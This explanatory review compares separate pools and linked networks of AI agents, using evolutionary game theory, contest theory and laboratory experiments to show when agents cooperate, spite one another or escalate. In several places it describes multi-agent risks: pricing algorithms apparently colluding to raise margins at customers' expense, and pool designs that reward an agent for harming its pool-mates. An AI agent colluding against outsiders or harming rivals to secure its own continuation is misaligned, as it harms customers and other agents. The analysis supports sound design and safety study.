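# Cooperation and Competitive Escalation among AI Agents in Separate Pools and Linked Networks

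## What a partition divides and what counts as escalation

Many computer programs now choose their own actions, increasingly alongside one another. An agent is such a program or a person in the same position, and an LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to make its choices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that interacting AI systems bring risks of their own. Anyone who runs many agents has to decide whether to keep them in separate groups or connect them all, and the choice may affect whether they cooperate, compete harder or team up against outsiders.

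An operator can divide computing time among twelve software agents by putting them in four sealed pools of three, each with 30 processor-hours a day, or by letting all twelve draw on one system with 120. The supply is 10 hours per agent either way, but the partition changes which agents can deprive each other of time. A greedy agent in a pool can take at most 30 hours and deprive two others, while on the shared system it can take 120 and deprive eleven.

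Network theorists draw each agent as a node and each connection as a link, and the number of links an agent has is its degree. In a pool of three where everybody deals with everybody, the degree is two; on the shared system it is eleven. A pool is a set of agents with no links to agents outside it, and a partition is the division of a population into pools. In a linked network some chain of links leads from every agent to every other. (Links can run one way, as when one agent reads another's log without showing its own. The chains then have to exist in both directions.)

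Degree does not determine whether all the agents are connected. If the twelve agents form a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours, there are still twelve links and each agent still has degree two, as in the four triangles, but escalation that starts with one agent can now spread to all the others. Agents with the same degree can also occupy different positions in the network. *Structural symmetry in evolutionary games* (2015) uses the Frucht graph, which has twelve nodes with three links each, to show that how a strategy spreads can depend on where it starts.

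### The four layers

Links between agents serve different functions. In the interaction network, two agents are linked if one's action changes the other's payoff. In the information network, linked agents observe or message each other. In the copying network, successful strategies spread from one agent to another, either because agents imitate them or because an operator duplicates them. A shared stake is a prize or limited resource for which a set of agents competes.

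An operator can divide one layer and leave the others whole. Suppose twelve agents are split into pools of three, and each pool has its own processors, so that no agent can slow down an agent in another pool. This divides the interaction layer. But all twelve may still read the same usage log, the operator may replace the worst of the twelve every week with a copy of the best, and a bonus may go to the most productive of the twelve. These agents are separated in only one of the four layers. If the operator divides every layer along the same lines, the twelve agents become four independent systems of three.

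Evolutionary theorists have long distinguished interaction from copying. *Structural symmetry in evolutionary games* describes models with two graphs, one for who plays whom and one for where a player's offspring go. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets the second as learning, in which individuals copy their neighbours' strategies, favouring the successful ones. An agent's interaction and copying partners can differ even when a model has only one graph. If each agent on the ring of twelve hosts a joint project with its two neighbours, it takes part in its own project and both of theirs, so it shares a project with four others but copies from only two. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* points out that this mismatch is built into the usual way of putting group games on a graph.

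*Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) reports an unusually clean experiment on the information layer. Groups of nine people played as sellers in three markets of three, which were reshuffled every round for 60 rounds. Sellers chose one of five output levels from 20 to 40 units without knowing the payoff rule. The rule was the same in every condition, and only the feedback varied. Some sellers saw what their two direct rivals had just produced and earned, some saw the same figures for two people in the same role in other markets, and some saw both. Average output was 32.96 units for those who saw their rivals, 30.32 for those who saw their counterparts in other markets and 31.71 for those who saw both.

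The explanation is imitation. Within one market, whoever produces most earns most as long as the price stays above zero, so a seller who copies the top earner among direct rivals copies the most aggressive one. But a seller who watches counterparts in other markets can see that overproduction costs the overproducer money. Strictly, then, the design changes two layers, since people can copy only what they can see. *Does Information about Competitors actions increase or decrease competition* (2000) is consistent with this explanation, since its experimental markets were more competitive when firms learned each rival's actions and profits than when they learned only averages.

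*Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* (2006) isolates the effect of a shared stake. People played for cash prizes in a game where helping a partner cost the helper something, and the researchers varied how local the competition for the prizes was. People helped less when they competed with the people they played with, because helping a partner then also meant helping a rival. The game between partners stayed the same while the set of rivals changed, so it makes sense to distinguish the shared stake from the interaction. The distinction is partly a convention, because winning a prize that someone else wanted also changes that person's payoff, and every shared stake could therefore be classed as interaction.

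In many experiments, one link carries two layers, such as observation and punishment. Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2010), in *An experimental analysis of team production in networks*, gave people the same team task on a line, a circle, a star and a complete network, with links that carried only information. Contributions differed across the networks, and the star did best among the incomplete ones. *The Vertical Cooperative* (2018), by the same three economists, let neighbours both observe and punish each other. The star did well again, but that result alone doesn't show how much was due to observation and how much to punishment.

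### Four games and their measures

Cooperation means bearing a cost that gives others a larger benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each decide whether to do so. *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium* writes the cost as *c* and the benefit as *b*; with *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, a player's payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
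| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns one unit more than cooperating whatever the partner does, but two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get nothing. In the same paper's network game, each cooperator loses *c* and each player receives *b* times the fraction of its neighbours that cooperate. Averaging over neighbours instead of summing stops an agent with eleven neighbours from earning more merely because it plays more games.

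In a public goods game, each contribution benefits the whole group. For example, three agents hold 10 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they put in a common pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among them. If all three contribute everything, each ends with 15. If one keeps its tokens and the other two contribute theirs, all three get 10 from the pot, so the free rider ends with 20 and the contributors with 10 each. A contributor gets back half of every token it gives, and experimenters call that fraction the marginal per capita return. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* describes the multilevel version, in which players can give either to a fund for their own subgroup or to one for everybody.

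In a common-pool resource game, the agents take from a shared resource instead of giving to one. Suppose a lake starts with 60 fish, the most it can hold, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Three fishers can each take 10 fish every month indefinitely. If they each take 15, the remaining 15 fish grow to 30, and the fishers empty the lake in the second month. Each fisher then has 25 fish in total and can catch no more.

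A contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and nobody recovers what was spent. Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If both spend 10, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40. An agent that doubles its spending to 20 while the other stays at 10 wins two times in three and can expect about 47, so each is tempted to spend more. If both spend 25, each can expect 25, and neither can gain by changing its own spending alone. If both spend 50, their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

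These games call for different measures. The cooperation rate is the share of choices or tokens that go to others. Effort is what an agent spends to get ahead, and in a contest it is naturally reported as a share of the prize, which was 20, 50 and 100 per cent in the three cases above. Hammond and colleagues define welfare as an aggregate measure of how far a group's members achieve their objectives, so it depends on who belongs to the group.

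### Escalation and its lookalikes

Competitive escalation is a series of increases in costly effort, or in harm done to rivals, each made in response to the rivals' last move. In the contest, it would be a run of bids such as 10, 15, 20, 30. In the lake, one fisher takes 12, another responds by taking 15, and the first then takes 20, a pattern that Hammond and colleagues describe among agents that share a resource. A single defection is not escalation, because no further increase follows it. Stable hard competition is not escalation either: two agents that spend 25 each in every round waste half the prize, but neither drives the other to bid more. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. By that definition, two agents that defect on each other forever are in conflict,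 even though neither has escalated.

A researcher needs the order of moves to detect escalation, because a rising average is weak evidence of it. Output rose over time in Apesteguia and colleagues' markets when sellers could see their rivals. But sellers were reshuffled, so none could count on facing the same opponents again, and sellers who copy the previous round's top earner will gradually raise their output without any retaliation.

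The length of the record affects what a study finds, too. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, also ran markets in which sellers saw each rival's output and profit. These markets became highly competitive within 50 periods. By 100 periods the sellers had begun to cut output, and it kept falling until it was far below the competitive level. A study of 50 or 60 rounds would have missed this decline.

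The second half was collusion, which is cooperation among competitors at the expense of outsiders, such as customers. The price rule in Apesteguia and colleagues' experiment shows how much outsiders can lose. The price is 120 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the three sellers limit output to 20 units each, the price is 60 and each earns 1,200. At 30 units each, where no seller can gain by changing output alone, the price is 30 and each earns 900. At 40 units each, the price and profits are zero. The buyers' gain, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, is 1,800 in the first case, 4,050 in the second and 7,200 in the third. Sellers and buyers together gain 5,400, 6,750 and 7,200, so a measure that covered only the sellers would rank the three outcomes in the reverse of their order by combined gain.

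Low cooperation rates can be misread in other ways. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, people put money into the global fund in 68.1 per cent of choices when that was the only fund, and in 44.7 per cent when they could also give to a local one. Total cooperation did not fall. People had moved some of their giving to the local fund, which may well be bad for the global project (groups met its targets much less often) but involves no rise in hostility. People can also withhold cooperation to enforce contributions. Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016), in *Think global, act local*, had groups of about 39 people play a public goods game and, after each round, a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. Players defected against neighbours who had given little to the common fund, and low contributors whose neighbours both defected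 against them gave more afterwards. If we counted only defections in the prisoner's dilemma, we would mistake this enforcement for a breakdown in cooperation.

### The comparison that would isolate a partition

The ideal experiment changes only the links, one layer at a time, and keeps the agents, their instructions, the group size, the incentives and the total resources the same. Comparing the four triangles with the ring of twelve comes close to this. Both networks have twelve agents and twelve links, and each agent has two neighbours. If each agent hosts a joint project with its neighbours, every agent takes part in three projects of three members. The match is imperfect because an agent's contribution reaches four others on the ring but only two in a triangle.

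The most obvious comparison, four pools of three against one group of twelve, is a much weaker test of partitioning because group size changes the incentives in a public goods game. If the multiplier stays at 1.5, a contributor's own return on a token drops from 0.5 in a pool of three to 0.125 in the group of twelve. Keeping that return at 0.5 requires raising the multiplier to 6, and full cooperation then pays each agent 60 tokens instead of 15. Either way, any difference in behaviour could come from the changed payoffs rather than the partition.

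*Unity Through Rivalry*, by Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen, comes closer, but with human players. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma either in isolation or in a tournament against another pair. Cooperation within pairs was higher in the tournament. Winning paid nothing, so money cannot explain the difference. However, players in a tournament presumably also learn something about how another pair is doing, which again involves the information layer.

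Linked populations also need more agents to produce the same number of independent observations. Twelve agents in four sealed pools provide four independent observations, but the same twelve on a ring provide only one. Apesteguia and colleagues recruited 162 people and had six independent observations per condition.

Their study examines one market through theory, simulation and a laboratory experiment, so it is a fairly good guide to the uses of each. Mathematical theory shows what follows from stated rules of behaviour, usually in the very long run. Under most of the imitation rules they examined, output settles at 40 units when sellers watch their rivals and at 30 when they watch counterparts elsewhere. Simulation tests whether the result holds over a limited time and with some error. Simulated imitators who chose at random a fifth of the time averaged 37.7 and 30.3 units respectively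 over 60 rounds. People in the laboratory produced 32.96 and 30.32, so output was again higher when sellers watched their rivals, but the gap was about a third of the simulated one. In every condition, more than a quarter of people's choices copied nothing they had seen in the previous round.

Experiments with LLM agents resemble laboratory experiments with people, except that the experimenter can put exact copies of the same program into both arrangements. With people, the best available method is random assignment. Field records come from markets with real stakes and paying customers. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing sellers after German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. But the owners decided who adopted the software and when, and no experimenter changed the links while keeping everything else the same.

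## Theory: when separation or connection favours cooperation

Evolutionary game theory makes opposite predictions for the ring of twelve and the four sealed triangles, although every agent in both has two neighbours. Agents that help their neighbours can spread on the ring but not in the triangles, where agents that give up some of their own payoff to hurt their neighbours can sometimes spread. In the models behind these predictions, each agent has a fixed strategy and does not reason, remember or talk. A strategy spreads faster when it earns more, because other agents copy it or because the agents using it leave more offspring.

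### How clusters protect cooperators

In a population where everyone deals with everyone, a defector receives as much help as a cooperator and gives none, so cooperators die out. In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Nowak and May showed that location can change this. They placed cooperators and defectors on the squares of a grid. In each round every player played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, and then each square went to the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Strategies spread only to nearby squares, so cooperators formed clusters. A cooperator inside a cluster got help from all sides. Defectors could exploit only the cluster's edge, and as they spread they increasingly faced other defectors. For some payoffs the two types coexisted indefinitely.

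Suppose that on the ring, helping costs 1 and is worth 3, each agent receives the average of what its two neighbours give, and a stretch of cooperators borders a stretch of defectors. One agent drops out at random and is replaced by a copy of one of its two neighbours, with the higher earner more likely to be copied. If the defector at the border drops out, the competitors are the last cooperator, which earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and a defector among defectors, which earns 0. If the last cooperator drops out, the competitors are a cooperator among cooperators, which earns 2, and the border defector, which earns 1.5. In both cases, the cooperator earns 0.5 more. For a benefit *b* and a cost *c*, the difference is *b*/2 − *c*, so cooperators tend to advance when the benefit is more than twice the cost.

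The threshold of two equals the number of neighbours each agent has on a ring. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) found that this pattern extends to other networks, where selection favours cooperation if *b*/*c* exceeds the degree *k*, the number of neighbours per agent. Theorists call this network reciprocity, although no agent in the model returns a favour on purpose. Cooperation can spread because a helper's neighbours are often its own copies. An agent with more neighbours spreads its help more thinly, so less of it reaches those copies.

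The rule assumes weak selection, meaning that the game only slightly changes an agent's chance of being copied, and a large network in which each agent has few links. Selection "favours" cooperation if a lone cooperator is more likely to eventually take over than it would be if payoffs made no difference. For one cooperator among 99 defectors, that baseline is 1 per cent. With four neighbours each, a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and a selection strength of 1 per cent, the cooperator's chance is about 1.09 per cent, against 0.92 per cent for a lone defector among cooperators, so luck still decides most cases.

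The order of events affects whether cooperation can spread. On the ring above, an agent died at random and its neighbours competed for the place, which is called death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating, an agent is first chosen from the whole population to reproduce, with better odds for higher earners, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. The last cooperator, with 0.5, then competes directly with the border defector, with 1.5, and the defector has the better odds however large the benefit. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* lists the thresholds by updating rule: *k* for death-birth, *k* + 2 for an imitation rule, and none for birth-death, where defection always prevails. Under the imitation rule, an agent can also keep its own strategy, so it competes with its neighbours for its own place.

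Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, explain the difference between death-birth and birth-death updating by how far benefits and competition reach. A network supports cooperation only if benefits stay closer to the helper than competition does. Under death-birth updating, an agent helps its immediate neighbours but competes with their neighbours, two steps away, whereas under birth-death updating it competes with the agents it helps.

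### One network of 100 or twenty pools of five

For weak selection, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact threshold on any network. Their method follows strategies backwards in time. An agent got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, so each line of descent is a random walk across the network. Two agents whose walks soon meet have a recent common ancestor and probably share a strategy. If *t*ₙ is the expected meeting time for two agents at the ends of an *n*-step random walk, selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating when

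*b*(*t*₃ − *t*₁) > *c* *t*₂.

The right-hand side is the cost of being more cooperative than one's competitors two steps away. The left-hand side is the advantage that offsets this cost. A cooperator gets help from agents one step away, while its competitors get help from agents who are, on average, three steps from the cooperator. The cooperator has this advantage if its neighbours resemble it more than those distant agents do.

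If all *N* agents have *k* equal links, then *t*₁ = *N* − 1, *t*₂ = *N* − 2 and *t*₃ = *N* + *N*/*k* − 3, and the condition becomes

*b*/*c* > (*N* − 2)/(*N*/*k* − 2),

provided that *N*/*k* is greater than 2. For 100 agents with four neighbours each, in one linked network, the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26. It approaches the simple rule's 4 as the network grows. Allen and colleagues also checked the theory against simulations on irregular networks of 100 agents, and it remained accurate when cooperation cost 2.5 per cent of an agent's reproductive rate.

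If the 100 agents are instead divided into 20 sealed pools of five, in which each agent deals with all the others and copies only pool-mates, each still has four neighbours, but *N* is now 5 and the formula gives 3/(1.25 − 2) = −4. The negative value means that no benefit, however large, can make selection favour helping. A three-step random walk in so small a pool often ends where it began, so the agents "three steps away" from a cooperator resemble it more than its neighbours do.

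The negative number means that selection favours giving up 1 unit of payoff to do more than 4 units of harm, or more than 1 to each of the four pool-mates. This is spite, which *How Can We Promote Cooperation in an Uncooperative Society?*, in Scientific American, describes as a willingness "to pay a cost for others to lose". An agent in a sealed pool spreads by earning more than its pool-mates, so lowering their earnings helps it as much as raising its own. The imitators in Apesteguia and colleagues' markets were in the same position. A seller who raised output from 30 units to 40 while both rivals stayed at 30 gave up 100 in profit but reduced each rival's profit by 300.

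The prediction for sealed pools is fairly robust. The four updating rules in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* all give this same condition for a group in which everybody deals with everybody. *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games* finds a related effect in games with more than two players: smaller well-mixed populations are less conducive to cooperation, because cooperators compete more with one another. The thresholds are 2.5 for the ring of twelve and −2 for the four triangles.

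### Joining uncooperative groups

The twenty pools behave very differently if an agent from another pool even very occasionally fills a vacancy. Allen and colleagues also derive the threshold for this case. For twenty pools of five it is 4.26, the same as for the single network where each agent has four neighbours.

Cooperators are still at a disadvantage inside each pool. But when copying between pools is very rare, every pool becomes all cooperators or all defectors before the next outsider arrives. A defector that arrives in a cooperating pool is more likely to take it over than a cooperator that arrives in a defecting pool. But a cooperating pool earns more, so its members win more vacancies in other pools and lose fewer of their own to outsiders. For pools of five, these two effects balance when the benefit is four times the cost. The threshold is higher than four because the original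 cooperator must first take over its own pool, without the help of a cooperating pool's higher earnings. That step matters less when there are more pools left to win, so the threshold falls from 16 with two pools to 6 with four and 4.26 with twenty.

Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) show in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* that groups which inhibit cooperation while separate can support it once they are connected in the right way, sometimes by a single link. In a star, one hub is linked to many leaves, which have no other links. All leaves get the same help from the hub, so a leaf that helps differs from its competitors only in bearing the cost, and selection never favours helping. If we link the hubs of two large stars, the benefit-to-cost threshold for cooperation becomes 2.5. A hub surrounded by cooperating leaves earns more than one surrounded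 by defectors, and its strategy can spread to the other star through the new link. With many stars whose hubs are all linked to each other, the threshold falls towards 1.5.

Joining pools fails to support cooperation if they mix too much. Suppose each agent in the twenty pools of five spends some share of its dealings, and of its copying, on the 95 agents outside its pool. If that share is a tenth, the threshold for cooperation rises from 4.26 to about 5.4, and if it is half, to about 22. At four fifths, cooperation is impossible again, because the pools have more or less merged into one population in which help goes to everyone.

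Cooperation can also fail because the groups differ in size. For two fully connected pools with very weak ties between them, Allen and colleagues' formula allows cooperation only if the square of the difference in size is smaller than the total number of agents. With ten agents, the threshold is 16 for a five-five split and 27.6 for a six-four split, while a seven-three split rules cooperation out.

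In that model, the threshold falls steadily as the ties weaken, until they vanish and cooperation becomes impossible. In other models, an intermediate level of connection works best. Jiang and Perc (2013) simulated groups with regular, random and scale-free internal networks (in a scale-free network, a few agents have very many links) and found that cooperation spread best with an intermediate fraction of links between groups. Both results imply that complete separation and thorough mixing are bad for cooperation, but they imply different numbers of links for an operator to add.

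The number of links is a poor guide to whether a network favours cooperation. If 100 agents are all linked to one another, but each has a favourite partner who accounts for about half of its dealings, the threshold is about 4.1, slightly lower than for the sparse network with four neighbours each. Allen, Lippner and Nowak capture this with an "effective degree", which counts the contacts among whom an agent really divides its time. Benjamin Allen told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that global connections "are no substitute for a small number of strong local connections". Allen and his colleagues also show that a well-structured group can make up for a poorly structured one. If a large ring and an equally large fully connected group have only very weak ties between them, the effective degree of the whole is close to 4, although agents in the fully connected group may have thousands of links.

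Many networks don't support cooperation at all. Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents with equally strong links. Cooperation was possible only in the 71 per cent with a positive threshold, which was always higher than the network's average degree. Cooperation became harder and eventually impossible as the average degree rose, though networks with the same average varied considerably. Even knowing how many links each agent has isn't enough to determine the threshold.

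The threshold for cooperation also depends on how often agents reconsider their strategies. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* models agents that do so at different rates. In large networks, the threshold is about the average degree if all rates are equal, and lower if better-connected agents reconsider less often.

All of these networks are fixed. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* studies agents that can change their links, so cooperators can leave bad partnerships. In Akçay's *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (2018), by contrast, newcomers either inherit their parent's contacts or link to others at random. Cooperation evolves while random links are rare. Once cooperation is common, random contacts are likely to cooperate too, so selection favours more random linking, and cooperation collapses.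 If each link reduces an agent's payoff, this can prevent the collapse, but the reduction can cancel some or all of the gains from cooperation. So if an operator sets up a network that favours cooperation and then lets the agents rewire it, the network may not stay that way for long.

### When whole groups replace each other

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) treats group selection as a separate mechanism from network reciprocity. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) describes the standard model. Individuals play only with members of their own group, those with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and offspring join their parent's group. When a group reaches its maximum size, it can split in two, and the new group replaces another. Defectors do better than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups with more cooperators grow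 faster and split more often.

If selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation has the advantage when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*,

where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* the number of groups. For 20 groups of five, the threshold is 1.25. The same 100 individuals in four groups of 25 would need 7.25. Small groups help because chance soon makes them all cooperators or all defectors, and having many groups gives selection more to choose from.

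With pools of the same size and number, the threshold is 1.25 in Traulsen and Nowak's model and −4 in the sealed pools. The results differ because a successful strategy can't leave a sealed pool, whereas in Traulsen and Nowak's model it leaves whenever its group splits. Cooperators then move together, so a lone cooperator doesn't have to win over a pool of defectors. This is also why the threshold in their model is below the 4.26 for pools that exchange single agents.

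Migration makes Traulsen and Nowak's condition harder to meet. It makes groups more alike, and a defector who moves into a cooperating group can destroy its cooperation. In joined pools, by contrast, a little copying from outside rescues cooperation. The results differ because groups that split can already spread their strategy, so migration only adds mixing, whereas a strategy can spread from one pool to another only through copying between them. Pichugin (2015) writes that defectors are better at taking over the groups they enter, but cooperating groups send out more migrants. He also notes that later work by Hauert and colleagues found that rare migration can favour cooperation.

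Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, are more sceptical about group selection. In their models, competition between groups doesn't reliably support cooperation, because groups quickly become very similar, leaving few differences for selection to act on. Cooperation did much better when the same individuals also met repeatedly. Traulsen and Nowak's condition depends on groups staying different, so it is less likely to hold when something makes them alike, such as one operator giving every pool the same standard instructions.

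The thresholds of 1.25 for splitting groups and 4.26 for a sparse network don't measure how much better one is for cooperation than the other, because the models differ in who dies, who reproduces and where the copies go. A design that doesn't follow a model's updating rule can't rely on that model's threshold. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that even when two populations follow the same rule, the critical ratio gives only the point at which selection begins to help cooperators, not how much it helps them beyond that point. One population can therefore have a lower threshold than another and still give a lone cooperator a worse chance of taking over once the benefit is large.

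### A game in which clusters hurt

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators gain from being next to other cooperators. Hauert and Doebeli (2004), in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, studied a milder dilemma in which clustering can reduce cooperation. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it costs 2 in total, and a clear road is worth 3 to each driver. If both shovel, they split the cost and each ends up with 2. If only one shovels, the shoveller gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get nothing. So if one driver stays in the car, the other does better by shovelling, because 1 is better than nothing.

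When everyone meets everyone, this snowdrift game settles with half the population shovelling, because staying in the car brings a higher payoff when more than half shovel and a lower one when fewer do. On a grid, Hauert and Doebeli often found fewer cooperators than in the mixed population, and none when the cost was high enough relative to the benefit. Local copying makes neighbours alike, but in this game a player does better by acting differently from its neighbours. Cooperators ended up in thin, branching lines instead of compact clusters, which left them exposed to defectors on both sides. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) cites the result as a warning against assuming that networks always help.

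Much of the work that AI agents share resembles a snowdrift game more than a prisoner's dilemma, which matters for how AI systems are designed. If a group of agents needs one of them to fix a broken tool, and each would rather fix it than go without, separating them into tight clusters whose members learn from each other could leave fewer of them willing to fix it.

### Which layer the boundary divides

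In most of these models, the same boundary limits both whom agents interact with and whom they copy. Allen and colleagues also provide a formula for agents that interact on one network and copy on another. The table applies this formula and the results above to 100 agents in a prisoner's dilemma under death-birth updating. Multiples in the table are of the actor's cost.

| Who affects whom | Who copies whom | Selection favours helping if the benefit exceeds | Selection favours harming if the harm exceeds |
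|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours | The same four, in one linked network | 4.26 times the cost | Never |
| Pools of five | Pool-mates, very rarely outsiders | 4.26 times the cost | Never |
| Pools of five | Pool-mates only | Never | 4 times the cost |
| Pools of five | All 100 | Never | 99 times the cost |
| All 100 | Four neighbours | Never | 99 times the cost |
| All 100 | All 100 | Never | 99 times the cost |

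The three arrangements with pools of five have practically the same boundaries on interaction and differ only in copying. Cooperation is possible when a little copying crosses the boundary, but not when none or all of it does. Moderately damaging spite can spread only under complete separation. In the last three rows, spite is nearly ruled out as well, because it would have to do 99 times as much harm to its target as to the agent inflicting it.

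Cooperation in this model requires both interaction and copying to be local, with just enough copying between pools for a successful pool to spread. If copies can land anywhere among the 100, a helper's pool-mates are no more likely to be helpers than anyone else, so it puts itself at a disadvantage to help mostly unrelated agents. If copying is local but interaction is global, the helper has copies of itself nearby, but its help reaches them and their competitors equally.

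Where an agent goes after copying matters as much as whom it copies. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* covers a family of models called evolutionary set theory, in which agents belong to sets and interact with fellow members. They can copy anyone in the population, but they copy the other agent's memberships along with its strategy, so a successful helper's imitators join it. This makes cooperation possible even though copying is global. The paper finds that the threshold for cooperation is a U-shaped function of how often agents switch sets at random. If they switch too rarely, helpers can't escape the defectors who follow them, and if they switch too often, helpers become separated from each other.

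Experimenters have tested the degree rule on people, and how far LLM agents imitate successful neighbours is also an empirical question. But an operator can impose copying whether or not the agents would imitate on their own. If the operator of the four pools of three keeps replacing the worst of all twelve agents with a copy of the best, helpers have no advantage in the models. Replacing the worst pool with a copy of the best pool is closer to Traulsen and Nowak's model, in which agents benefit from helping their pool-mates because the pool succeeds or fails together. If the operator instead replaces the worst agent in each pool with a copy of that pool's best, an agent can secure its future by making its two pool-mates do worse.

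## Theory and simulation: when rivalry escalates

Agents in the evolutionary models have fixed strategies and do not weigh whether a fight is worth the resources it uses. Contest theory, which economists apply to lobbying, patent races and wars, assumes that agents do weigh this and works out how much each will spend to win. In its simplest model, splitting agents into pools reduces that spending. But much of the reduction can come from smaller prizes or fewer rivals per agent, which an operator could arrange without separating the agents.

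### One prize or several

In the contest described earlier, each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a lottery contest, or a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock. Suppose *n* agents compete for a prize *V*. An agent that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *Y* can expect *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)², so it keeps adding until *V* times that figure falls to 1. If all *n* agents spend the same, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend

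*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two rivals therefore use up half the prize's value, and three use up two thirds. The table applies the formula to twelve agents and prizes worth a total of 120.

| Arrangement | Prize in each contest | Spending per agent | Total spending | Prize money minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contest of twelve | 120 | 9.17 | 110 | 10 |
| Four pools of three | 30 | 6.67 | 80 | 40 |
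| Six pairs | 20 | 5 | 60 | 60 |

The saving disappears if the winners of the pools then meet in a final for the whole 120. The four finalists spend 90 in total, or 22.5 each. A place in the final is therefore worth 120/4 − 22.5 = 7.5, and the three agents in each pool spend a total of 5 competing for it. Across the four pools that adds 20, which brings total spending back to 110. Spending also rises if the operator gives each of the four pools the full prize of 120, in which case the agents would spend 320 in total.

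Dividing the agents and dividing the prize are separate changes. If the operator keeps all twelve agents in one contest but offers four prizes of 30, drawing winners one at a time and excluding each from later draws, the agents spend about 92.5. Smaller prizes therefore account for 17.5 of the 30 units that pools of three save, and dividing the agents accounts for the other 12.5. This agrees with *The beauty of "bigness"* (Fu and Lu, 2009), which shows that, under a mild condition, one contest draws more effort from identical contestants than any set of smaller ones. *The beauty of "bigness" in contest design* (Fu and Lu, 2006) describes this as an increasing return to scale. Here, going from three agents and one prize to twelve agents and four prizes quadruples the contest but multiplies spending by 4.6.

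Chowdhury and Kim (2017) found in *Small, yet Beautiful* that the ranking reverses if the operator selects all the winners at once or eliminates the losers one by one. Suppose the operator draws four winners as a group, with each possible group's chance proportional to its members' total spending. An agent that spends nothing would still win 27 per cent of the time, because it can be drawn with others that did spend. It would win 33 per cent of the time if it spent as much as everyone else. The twelve agents therefore spend only 20 in total, and splitting them into four pools with one winner each would raise that to 80.

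The operator can also reduce spending by letting luck matter more. *Interconnected Conflict* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou, 2024) uses a version of the contest in which an agent's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to some power between 0 and 1. If the power is one half, an agent that spends four times as much as its rival is only twice as likely to win, and every spending figure in the table halves. Twelve agents in one such contest would spend 55 in total, less than the 80 they would spend in pools of three under the original rule.

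### When agents differ in ability

These contestants are all identical, but Moldovanu and Sela (2004), in *Contest Architecture*, study contestants who differ in ability and know only their own. Whoever makes the greatest effort wins. If each further unit of effort is as hard for a contestant as the last, a single contest with a single prize draws the most total effort. If each further unit is harder than the last, splitting the contestants into groups can draw more.

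An example using their formulas shows why. Suppose four agents compete for 100 in a single contest, or in two pairs for 50 each. Each agent's cost per unit of effort is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. In the single contest, an agent with the lowest possible cost makes an effort of 164, but one with a cost of 0.9 makes an effort of only 0.9, because it has almost no chance of winning. In pairs, the same two types of agent would make efforts of 69 and 10.5. The extra effort from strong agents in the single contest outweighs the lost effort from weak ones, so expected total effort is higher, at 146 against 123.

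If the cost instead rises with the square of effort, very high efforts are no longer worthwhile for the strong agents. The single contest now produces 18.9 units of effort on average and the two pairs produce 20.6. The expected total cost is the same as before, about 86 in the single contest and 81 in the pairs. Splitting these agents therefore increases their effort but lowers its total cost. This makes things worse if the effort consists of attacks on rivals, but still helps if the operator is worried about wasted computing time.

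Moldovanu and Sela write mainly for a designer who wants effort, such as a firm that runs a promotion tournament. When the designer cares only about the greatest effort, they recommend two divisions whose winners meet in a final, if there are enough contestants and each added unit of effort is as hard for an agent as the last. An operator who runs many agents and keeps only the best output has much the same aim, and could end up dividing the agents into separate pools because this makes the strongest ones try harder.

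### Whether the bidding settles

The spending figures above describe stable hard competition, but agents may escalate before they reach it. With a prize of 100, an agent whose rival spends 10 does best to spend 21.6. The rival's best reply is 24.9, and the increases stop at 25. An agent whose rival spends 50 does best to spend only 20.7, so two agents that weigh costs against the prize won't keep raising each other's spending indefinitely.

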